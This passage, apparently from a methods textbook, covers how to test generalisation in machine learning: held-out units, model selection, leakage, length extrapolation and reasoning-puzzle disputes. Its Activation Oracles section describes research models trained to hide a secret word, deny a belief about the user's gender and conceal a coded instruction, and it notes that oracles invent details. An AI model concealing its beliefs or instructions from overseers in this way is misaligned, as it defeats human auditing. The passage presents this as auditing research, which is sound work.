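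In the blood-test example, the healthy samples came from students and the others from patients, so no source contains both classes. Holding out the students would leave no healthy samples to train on. Splitting the data differently can't fix this, and the company would have to collect samples from both healthy and ill people in each source.

Suppose the adding network's training sums come from the till receipts of ten shops. In some shops nearly every price ends in 99, so the network could add these prices by memorising a few endings. Holding out a shop with more varied prices would expose this. But if no shop sells anything for more than 1,000 euros, no choice of shop tests larger numbers. Holding out each unit in turn only tests differences between the units, so a developer who cares about longer numbers has to split by length instead.

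### How many units are enough

Thousands of scans from one new hospital still amount to one new hospital. If $\sigma_b$ is the spread of true accuracy between units and $\sigma_w$ the spread of results within a unit, the variance of the average over $k$ independent units with $n$ examples each is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{kn}$$

More scans per hospital reduce only the second term. The first can be large, as it is on PACS, a set of pictures in four styles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each style in turn. With ordinary training, accuracy on the held-out style was 97.8% for photographs, 88.1% for art, 79.1% for sketches and 78.0% for cartoons. They report an average of 85.7% with a standard error of 0.5 points, but that error only reflects variation between repeats of the experiment on the same four styles. If we treat the styles as a random sample of all styles,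 the 95% interval for the average runs from about 71% to 100%. Even this interval is optimistic, because the styles were not chosen at random.

A simpler calculation applies when each unit either passes or fails a threshold that the developer set in advance. If the method passes on a share $p$ of all units, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen units all pass is $p^k$. When they do all pass, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that

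$$p\ge 0.05^{1/k}$$

If a method succeeds on every held-out unit, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate across units is 5% with one unit, 55% with five and 74% with ten. It takes 29 units to reach 90%. Success at one or two hospitals is therefore weak evidence that a method works on new hospitals, and even ten successes are compatible with failure at a quarter of all hospitals. The calculation assumes a single fixed network and randomly chosen units. When units take turns being held out, the networks differ and their training sets overlap, so the bound is only a rough guide.

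### Choosing the model is part of the result

A developer rarely trains just one network. Learning rates, training times and other settings all need choosing, and in ordinary machine learning the developer picks whichever version does best on validation data from the training distribution. When the test unit is meant to differ from the training units, it is no longer obvious which data should decide. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They built DomainBed, a common test programme with seven image datasets, nine training methods and three such rules:

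- **Training-domain validation** sets aside part of every training unit and picks the version that does best on the pooled remainder. It assumes that the test unit resembles the training units.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** leaves out each training unit in turn, picks the settings with the best average on the units left out, and retrains on all of them. It assumes that training and test units come from one common population of units.
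- **Oracle selection** picks the version that does best on data from the test unit. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark, but they include it for comparison and limit each method to 20 looks at the test unit.

They trained 45,900 networks in all. The plain method, usually called empirical risk minimisation, pools the training units and minimises the average error. The other eight methods use the division into units. One of them, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training unit. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets and on Colored MNIST alone, where the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from unit to unit.

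| Selection rule | Plain training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Plain training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle selection | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No specialised method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any selection rule. The last two columns show how comparing methods under different rules can mislead. IRM with oracle selection scores 18 points higher than plain training with training-domain validation, but the lead disappears when both use training-domain validation.

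Plain training also beat earlier published results for specialised methods on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong *data augmentation* (training on altered copies of the pictures). A gain over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence that a specialised method helps. Such methods could still be useful, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that they might improve with the same treatment. Augmentation also affects what counts as a new unit, because turning some training pictures grey, for example, brings them closer to sketches. For the same reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz excluded rotated copies when the test was a new angle of rotation.

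Researchers can also misuse a held-out test without training on it. VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about pictures, re-splits an older dataset, VQA v2, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes three bad practices in its use. Most published methods relied on knowing how the split was made, for example by answering mostly "yes" where the common training answer was "no". Researchers also used the test set to choose between versions of a model. Finally, they retrained the model on a more balanced split before reporting its performance on ordinary data, so the two scores in a paper came from different models. Very simple methods, including one that generated answers at random, beat the best published results on some question types.

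Because the direction of the shift was known, a method could score well on the test by reversing the common answers. That method would fail on data where the common answers stay the same. One protection is to test the same model on several shifts that call for different adjustments, and on the ordinary distribution.

Another is to choose the model on units that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in December 2020, made this design common. In its tumour dataset, three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth supplies images for choosing the model, and a fifth supplies the test images. Its wildlife dataset uses 243 camera traps for training, 32 for choosing the model and 48 for testing. By the calculation above, the 48 test cameras can support a claim about new cameras, but the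 single test hospital can do little more than reveal a problem. WILDS is now mainly of historical interest because it predates today's large pretrained models, and outsiders usually can't confirm that such a model wasn't trained on the public images from the "new" hospital.

### Leakage through pretrained weights

The same doubt applies to DomainBed. Its larger networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and several of its test units also consist of photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looked for signs that test scores came from these starting weights and not from the training units. It compared *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the whole network on the training units, with *linear probing*, which adjusts only the last layer and so depends more on the starting weights.

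Fine-tuning beat linear probing on PACS sketches, by 77.1% to 45.9%, as one would normally expect when there is enough data. On PACS photographs the two were nearly level, at 97.4% and 97.7%. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, linear probing was ahead on average, by 67.9% to 65.5%. In most cases, linear probing did relatively better on test units that more closely resembled ImageNet. When Yu and colleagues used weights from MoCo-v2, a method that learns from images without labels, fine-tuning was ahead on OfficeHome, by 57.3% to 43.4%.

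This is good evidence that the starting weights supply much of the performance on photographs. It is weaker evidence that the test data leaked, because fine-tuning on a few styles can also damage useful features the network already had, and weights learned without labels may need more fine-tuning before they are useful. Developers can use any starting weights if they claim only that the finished system recognises objects in new styles. But if they claim that a training method learns from three styles how to handle a fourth, they have to show that the network couldn't already handle it before that training.

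Yu and colleagues also measured how much oracle selection inflates scores when each network is tested on several units. On one half of NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by background, selecting on the test unit raised accuracy by 1.26 points over ordinary selection. The gain fell to 0.84 points when the same network had two test units and to 0.72 when it had three. A setting that happens to suit one background is less likely to suit three. They therefore recommend testing each trained network on several units. They also recommend starting from weights learned without labels, or using no pretraining at all. When they retested ten methods this way, the ranking changed, so DomainBed's finding about plain training shouldn't be read as a permanent ranking of methods.

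### Reading a table of training against test distributions

Some studies train a method separately on each of several distributions, then test every resulting version on all of them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A2DEPT*, did this for a delivery problem in which vehicles must reach each customer within a time window. A2DEPT uses a language model to write complete solver programs and repeatedly revise the promising ones. Chen and colleagues evolved one solver on maps where customers form clusters, one on maps where they are scattered at random, and one on a mixture. The entries below are average gaps, the average percentage by which a solver's result falls short of the optimum, so lower is better.

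| Evolved on | Tested on clustered | Tested on random | Tested on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 23.05% | 32.52% | 28.77% |
| Random | 24.37% | 28.40% | 26.07% |
| Mixed | 25.87% | 31.07% | 28.50% |

Reading along the first row, the solver evolved on clustered maps seems to lose 9.47 points when it moves to random ones. But random maps may simply be harder. The solver evolved on random maps also has a gap of 28.40% there, so we can split the loss into two parts:

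$$\underbrace{32.52-23.05}_{9.47}=\underbrace{(32.52-28.40)}_{4.12}+\underbrace{(28.40-23.05)}_{5.35}$$

The first part compares two solvers on the same maps, so it is the better estimate of how much performance the clustered solver loses on an unfamiliar kind of map. The second compares each solver on its own kind of map, so it mostly reflects how hard the maps are, although the search may also have produced a better solver in one case than in the other. The random solver's results show the problem clearly, because it does better on clustered maps, which weren't used in its search, than on its own kind.

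It is therefore more useful to compare solvers within each column, to see whether those evolved on other types of map do worse than the one evolved on that type. On clustered and random maps they do, by 1.3 to 4.1 points. On mixed maps, evolving on the same type gave no clear advantage, since that solver came second, 2.4 points behind the one evolved on random maps and only 0.3 ahead of the one evolved on clustered maps.

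Chen and colleagues conclude that no solver collapses, because each solver's gap on other distributions stays within about 1.5 times its gap on its own. That ratio compares entries along a row of the table, so it includes differences in difficulty between distributions. Down each column, where solvers are compared on the same distribution, no outside solver has a gap more than about 1.15 times the local solver's, so the conclusion looks better supported than their own comparison suggests. They also infer that A2DEPT tends to find general strategies, but the evidence for this is weaker because the table gives no spread over repeated searches. On the paper's four standard benchmarks, repeated runs of A2DEPT with the same language model had standard deviations of 2 to 4 points, as large as most of the differences discussed here. The description of the test also doesn't make clear whether the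 diagonal entries come from fresh maps. If they come from the maps used in the search, they make the local solvers look better than they are.

Several searches per distribution and fresh maps for every cell would settle both points. Running one hand-written solver on all three kinds of map would also give a rough measure of their difficulty. As it stands, the table supports claims about three named distributions from one benchmark, all at gaps of more than 20%.

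### A worked case: Activation Oracles

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every *token* (a word or part of a word). These lists are the model's *activations*, and they hold whatever the model has worked out so far, in a form people can't read. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about them in ordinary English. An oracle is usually a further-trained copy of the model under study. It receives a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" together with some placeholder tokens, and the program adds one activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

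$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's activation, $v$ is the activation to explain, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. Dividing by $\lVert v\rVert$ lets the oracle accept activations of any size.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicted the words just before or after the point an activation came from. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, on topics such as sentiment, tense, gender and whether a statement is true. The last 64,000 were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

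#### New datasets

Their simplest test held out seven whole datasets and used 250 examples from each. The questions were whether a sentence is in a given language, whether a news story is on a given topic, whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, whether a headline is about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China (three datasets), and whether a historical figure is male. The oracles outperformed the untrained models, which scored close to chance, although Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the format was partly responsible for the untrained models' low scores.

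The seven datasets provide fewer than seven independent tests, because four come from a single earlier paper and three of those use the same question with different names. Some also resemble training tasks. The training questions included "Does this text mention London?" and "Am I reading about a male person here?", which are similar to asking whether a headline is about Obama or whether a historical figure is male. Language identification and grammatical number are better examples of new tasks.

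An oracle could also pass all seven by recovering the text from the activations and then answering from that text, as any language model could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. To rule it out, a test must use facts that the model knows but that the text doesn't contain.

#### Hidden knowledge

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied them to models that had been further trained to hold a secret. In the Taboo test, 20 versions of Gemma each give hints about a secret word but never state it. In the user-gender test, a model acts on a belief about the user's gender but denies having that belief. In the side-constraint test, a model follows a coded instruction that it won't reveal.

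| Test | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| Secret side constraint | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| User gender | 97% | 50% for guessing |
| Facts about fictional people, three open models | about 14% | about 5% for the untrained models |
| Facts about fictional people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | similar for oracles with less varied training |

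On the side constraint, prompting the model in the right way worked better than the oracle. The last two rows come from PersonaQA, in which a model learns the favourite food, sport and so on of 100 invented people. The oracle sees only activations from the sentence giving the person's name. A perfect score may be impossible here. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so the activations may not hold the facts in a stable form.

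These results are evidence of generalisation. The answers weren't in the text, the models were new to the oracles, and varied training data helped. The oracle with all three kinds of training did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. But the results also depended on the choice of token and layer. On Taboo, the oracles did noticeably better with the activation from one well-chosen token than with activations from the whole prompt. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which token is best. Oracles trained on layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model did well on layers in between but much worse on the earliest ones, which may also contain less of the relevant information.

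#### Invented answers

Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure, because they weren't trained to. In its summary of the work, Anthropic warned that an explanation may reflect the oracle's understanding more than the studied model's, and that oracles might make up plausible guesses. Follow-up studies in 2026 found that this happens often. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed. Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes.

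In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, each with a patient's name, age, sex, complaint and one key finding, and gave each explainer only the activation at the last token. An oracle that they had retrained gave the right name 1% of the time and an invented one 99% of the time. It gave the right sex 99% of the time, compared with 70% when given no information, so it was getting some information from the activation. Their own method, which turns the activation back into text and has a separate model answer from that text, gave the right name only 3% of the time but invented one only 10% of the time.

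A single activation may not contain the name in recoverable form, so failing to find it isn't necessarily the method's fault. Inventing a name is still a fault, because a doctor or auditor who reads a fluent answer can't tell that the sex is correct but the name is made up.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think the training data encouraged guessing, because the activations may not reveal the answers to many of its questions. They wrote new questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, whose answers the text so far didn't give away. With this and other changes, the score on their own set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still frequently invented details. They also found that some earlier results were too pessimistic. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to any question, which gave 50% accuracy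 on a test for flattery. But the oracle's preference for "Yes" was higher on a true case than on a false one 83% of the time, so it was getting information from the activations.

An auditor can filter out some of the guesses by asking the same question repeatedly. In a version of the Taboo test where the oracle was right 46.6% of the time, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per item and kept only items on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items were left. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on secret words. The best was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one, but an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal may have no such list.

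#### What the tests support

The results support named-shift claims, mostly comparative ones. On Taboo the oracle beats earlier methods that read activations, but it fails 79% of the time, so no claim with a small $\varepsilon$ holds there. User gender is the exception, with a failure rate of 3%. A family claim would need a stated set of shifts, such as all models made by training Gemma further in a certain way, and a figure for the worst of them. The 20 Taboo models are a start, but they share a base model and training recipe and vary the secret word, so they count as 20 units for a claim about new words and as one for a claim about new kinds of secret.

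One invented name already refutes the arbitrary-input claim. Another failure follows from the formula above, without any experiment. Since $v$ and $2v$ produce the same $h'$, the oracle must give the same answers about both, so its answers can't reflect how long an activation is or how large a change further training made to it.

A narrower claim might still be worth testing on arbitrary activations, but the tester would first have to say which activations count. Most lists of numbers of the right length never arise from any text, and nobody has defined what they mean. A sensible domain would specify a model, a set of layers and a class of questions, and include every activation the model can produce at those layers.

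Checking correctness is the harder problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes comparing each claim in an explanation with the source text. This catches invented names, but it would also mark a correctly revealed secret as unsupported, because the secret isn't in the text. Natural language autoencoders, a related kind of explainer, first learn from descriptions generated by a teacher model. The rest of their training relies on reconstruction, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Zhao and colleagues object that a good reconstruction doesn't confirm individual claims, because it may rest on the general gist or on a private code between the two models.

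Training a model further on known facts, as in PersonaQA, gives the tester the correct answers but doesn't guarantee that a particular activation contains the fact being tested. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. A test on arbitrary activations would have to measure the two separately, so that "I can't tell" counts as correct when the activation lacks the information and as a failure when it contains it.

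## Testing for a general rule: new combinations, longer inputs and harder cases

Testing on a held-out hospital or dataset shows how well a method works on one more source of data. Developers of systems that add, sort or follow instructions often make the broader claim that the system has learned a rule and will apply it correctly to inputs nobody has tried. A tester can check this by training the system on one kind of input the rule covers and testing it on another. The test inputs may combine familiar pieces in new ways, be longer than any in training, or take more steps to solve.

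### New combinations of familiar parts

SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands, is the best-known test of new combinations. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced it. The commands use 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct translation into actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, in 180 configurations on four splits of the commands.

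| Split | Commands missing from training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Length | All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The random split is an in-distribution test, and the networks needed little data to do well on it. When trained on only 4% of the commands, they were about 93% accurate on the rest. Long commands join two simple ones with "and" or "after", and even a training sample of 2% contained every simple command used in the test, each appearing eight times on average.

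On the length split, the networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to continue to the correct length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, accuracy fell with length, from 96% on commands needing 24 actions to 23% on those needing 48.

The networks did better on "turn left" than on "jump" because they saw the action LTURN in many contexts during training, including the translations of commands such as "walk left", but saw JUMP only by itself. Even the 90% they scored on "turn left" doesn't reflect a rule. In a typical run, one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

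It's debatable whether the "jump" split is a fair test. Nothing in the training data shows that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does, and the networks didn't have an English speaker's knowledge that it does. Lake and Baroni accept this point, and they also tried adding a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the other combinations was 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Someone who had grasped the rule should need only one or two, so the networks were generalising, but gradually and by similarity. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoids the problem of a word seen only on its own by using splits that put well-practised words in new arrangements, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised considerably more on these splits,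 though still not systematically.

Later systems did much better. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports substantial gains on the "jump" split with an architecture that handles word order and word meaning separately. Convolutional networks also improved on recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules. By 2022, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported at least 99% accuracy on every split, including length, with a language model that was given 14 worked examples and broke each command into parts. But that model had learned English from the web, where SCAN was public. The "jump" split only works as a test if the tester controls all of the model's training data, so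 a pretrained model's 99% shows that it can do the task but is much weaker evidence of how it would treat a word it had met only once.

### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Length is easier to control than meaning, and for addition the rule determines the right answer. The tester fixes the lengths used in training and plots accuracy separately for each length, continuing well past the longest one in training. Testing at a single length can be very misleading. A pooled score can be too, because nearly all uniformly random numbers of up to 20 digits have 19 or 20 digits, so shorter numbers barely affect the score.

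A test should count only exact answers. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets a 101-digit answer entirely right only 36% of the time. Partial credit can also make a change look useful when it isn't. In Shintani's experiments on sums with extra leading zeros, one way of building place value into the model raised the share of correct characters from 20% to 36%, but the share of fully correct answers stayed near zero.

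Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, found that results depended heavily on how the numbers were written. Their model failed to learn five-digit addition when numbers were split into chunks such as "32", and it struggled when they were split into single digits. With place-value labels between the digits, so that 32 became "3 10e1 2", it learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits.

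It still didn't learn a rule that was independent of length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters couldn't add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit sums, which is the same failure as the adding network's. Models trained on 30 digits, however, could add 60-digit numbers, and beyond a certain point more data made little difference. A tester who saw only one of these results could have concluded either that the models can't extrapolate or that they had learned addition, depending on which lengths were tested. The paper also proves that, for an idealised class of transformers, no algorithm can compute in general how long the training examples need to be.

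Most of the later progress came from changing the *position encoding*, which marks each token's place in the input to a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models). In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained models on sums of up to 10 digits. Ordinary training didn't extrapolate at all, but changing the encoding or the format of the sums extended the models' range to 12 digits. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) went from 5 digits in training to 20 in testing with encodings that record the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), each digit is encoded by its position within its own number, and models trained on up to 20 digits reached as much as 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

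Relative positions weren't enough for multiplication. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* put 50 long examples among 5,000 short ones, and the model could then multiply 35-digit numbers by 3-digit ones. This trick is useful and requires little extra data, but with it, a test at 35 digits shows only how few long examples the model needs.

The phrase "as much as 99%" also leaves out how much results vary between runs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports near-perfect 100-digit addition in some runs, but large differences among ten runs that varied only in their random seeds. Zhou and colleagues trained 15 models, combining three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the training data. They concluded that these two factors probably caused the variation, while the choice of position encoding did not. A claim about a training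 procedure therefore has to include the results from every seed. A developer can release only the best run, but should choose it on one set of lengths and test it on others.

### Equal scores, different rules

Random starting weights can matter this much because they may decide which rule the network learns. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) show this in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained small transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. Each network had two attention layers, which move information between positions, although one is enough for this task. All the networks they compared sorted perfectly at the training length. With the second attention layer switched off, some still sorted perfectly and others failed completely. The networks that needed both layers kept sorting almost perfectly on longer lists, while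 those that used only one did not.

The one-layer networks have trouble with numbers that lie close together, and they can't sort a run of consecutive numbers even at short lengths. If the numbers come from 1 to 128, sixteen random ones turn out to be consecutive about once in $10^{18}$ draws, so a random test at the training length will never find this failure (as with long carries in addition). In a random selection of $K$ different numbers from 1 to $N$, the expected share of neighbours in the sorted list that differ by exactly 1 is

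$$\frac{K}{N}$$

A list of 16 numbers contains one in eight of the possible values, a list of 64 contains half, and a list of 128 contains all of them. The longer lists are harder for these networks at least partly because their numbers are closer together. A tester could check this by giving the network 16 consecutive numbers, which changes the spacing but not the length.

Gatmiry and colleagues could also control whether networks used both layers by changing the scale of the starting weights. When the scale was the same for both layers, 26 of 100 networks used both. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised from 0.01 to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. The simpler solution did not consistently extrapolate better. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the pattern reversed and the one-layer solutions did better on long lists.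 The two-layer solutions failed when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists and common in long ones.

### Testing the steps

A rule such as schoolbook addition consists of small steps, so a tester can also check which step fails. If a tester holds out a random fifth of Shintani's two-digit sums, a lookup table of the digit combinations in the rest answers every held-out sum. The same table answers none of the held-out sums if the split holds out long chains of carries. A random split of arithmetic problems may therefore test only recall of digit facts.

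Once Shintani's model could handle the longer format and no longer treated the hundreds digit as a carry marker, it often got the leading digits right but the final digits wrong. Extra training on the leading digits hardly helped. Training on the final digits, given correct leading digits, raised accuracy on three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds from 31% to 54%, and to 73% in a larger model. Nearly all the larger model's remaining errors with correct leading digits were in the tens place. Another set of targeted examples then raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%. These experiments are good evidence about what had gone wrong, but they don't show that the final model generalises from two digits to three, because the added examples were aimed at three-digit sums.

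Step-by-step supervision trains a network on the intermediate states of a known algorithm as well as its final output, which is meant to teach it the rule directly. The network can still learn to produce the output without following those steps. Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined a standard network trained on the steps of insertion sort, which moves one item at a time into its place. After each step, they took the network's internal state and ran it through the part of the network that produces the final answer. For half of 64 test lists, the resulting answer was already in order after four steps, while insertion sort needed at least 14. The network's predictions of the intermediate states stayed poor throughout training.

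Reaching the answer early shows that the network wasn't following the algorithm, so the algorithm's correctness at all lengths is no reason to trust the network. The early answer can still be right, since every correct sorting method gives the same output. The redesigned network, which did extrapolate to longer lists, has much less freedom. After every step, it has to reduce its information about each item to one of six roles, such as "the item now being inserted", and the program compares the numbers for it. The result shows that a network can learn when to apply each step of a procedure that people have already broken down for it.

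Learning each step doesn't guarantee that a network will work on longer inputs either. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) laid out binary multiplication on a grid in which every step depends only on neighbouring cells, and trained six kinds of network to predict the grid's next state. The training states came from random points in multiplications of 2- to 6-bit numbers. All six networks learned to predict single steps perfectly. When Wei fed each output back in as the next input, five fell to 0% accuracy beyond the training lengths. The sixth, a network with 321 parameters that looks only at neighbouring cells, made no errors at any tested length up to 4,096 bits.

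Wei attributes the transformers' failures to attention weights that depend on grid size, so a step learned on small grids goes wrong on large ones. A test of single steps should therefore include states from large problems, and it can't replace a test of complete runs. The perfect score at 4,096 bits comes from 50 random pairs, which on its own supports a success rate of at least 94% with 95% confidence. The design is a better reason to expect a higher rate, because it applies the same local rule everywhere and rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, so small errors can't build up.

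### When difficulty isn't the only thing that changes

Testing a model on progressively larger problems is informative only if nothing but the difficulty changes. A language model's tokenizer may split longer numbers differently, longer answers may exceed the output limit, and some larger problems may have no solution. WEBench includes checks for some of these flaws. A dispute in 2025 showed how tests can go wrong without such checks.

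In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models (language models that write out long working before they answer) on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens of output, and a simulator checked every move.

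On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero once the problems passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. As the problems approached that size, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

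Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. The clearest objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so models were marked wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the long Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits, and that models sometimes deliberately cut their lists of moves short. Instead of a list of moves, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. They nearly always got it right, though there were few trials.

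The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues point out that most models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also reply that the Hanoi failures came far below the limit. The third column below uses Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no error at 99.5% accuracy per move |
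|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about one in a billion |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically none |

The list of moves first exceeds 64,000 tokens at 13 disks, so the output limit can't explain a failure at eight, as Lawsen concedes. The program is correct, but it shows only that the models knew a well-known algorithm and could write it down, while the claim under test was that they could carry it out.

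The last column suggests a simpler explanation for the collapse. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the puzzle with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks will therefore show a sudden drop even if the model's reasoning hasn't changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying how many of the first moves the model had to give, with the disks' labels shuffled to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed in the same way as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

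Shojaee and colleagues considered a related explanation, that randomness in how a model picks its words causes more errors in longer answers. They removed this randomness for one model, DeepSeek-R1, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With randomness, it had solved eight disks 18.2% of the time and collapsed at nine. This is weak evidence against accumulated errors. A model can make mistakes without randomness, and the Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle of each size, so repeated runs without randomness are nearly copies of one attempt. The collapse at nine disks is also consistent with a constant error rate, because 18.2% success with eight disks would then imply about 3% with nine, and 25 attempts could easily all fail.

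The position of the first error is harder to explain in this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, the first error should on average come equally late in both. The risk per move therefore also seems to rise with the size of the puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and the model still began to fail at around eight disks. They take this as evidence of a limit on the model's reasoning. The result rules out the output limit as the cause, but a complete solution for eight disks still needs 255 correct moves, so small errors can add up. *LEAD* (2026) separates the possible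 causes better by giving models the best strategy and having them write out the position after every move. The tester can then see whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested River Crossing using only solvable versions, the results were very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four, and had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three. The large version is easy because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so everyone stays with their own agent and the same two trips repeat until the end. This doesn't work with a boat for three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a test that increases it step by step can have its hardest cases near the start.

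Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the design to nine puzzles in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, with newer models that included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They again found sharp drops in accuracy beyond a threshold that differed from puzzle to puzzle. They reason that a model that follows a real algorithm should decline gradually, and that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But they also give the formula for accumulated errors, which implies that a model that follows the algorithm with only rare errors would collapse just as suddenly. They define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, which doesn't help to distinguish the two explanations, because every declining curve that isn't a straight line has such a point.

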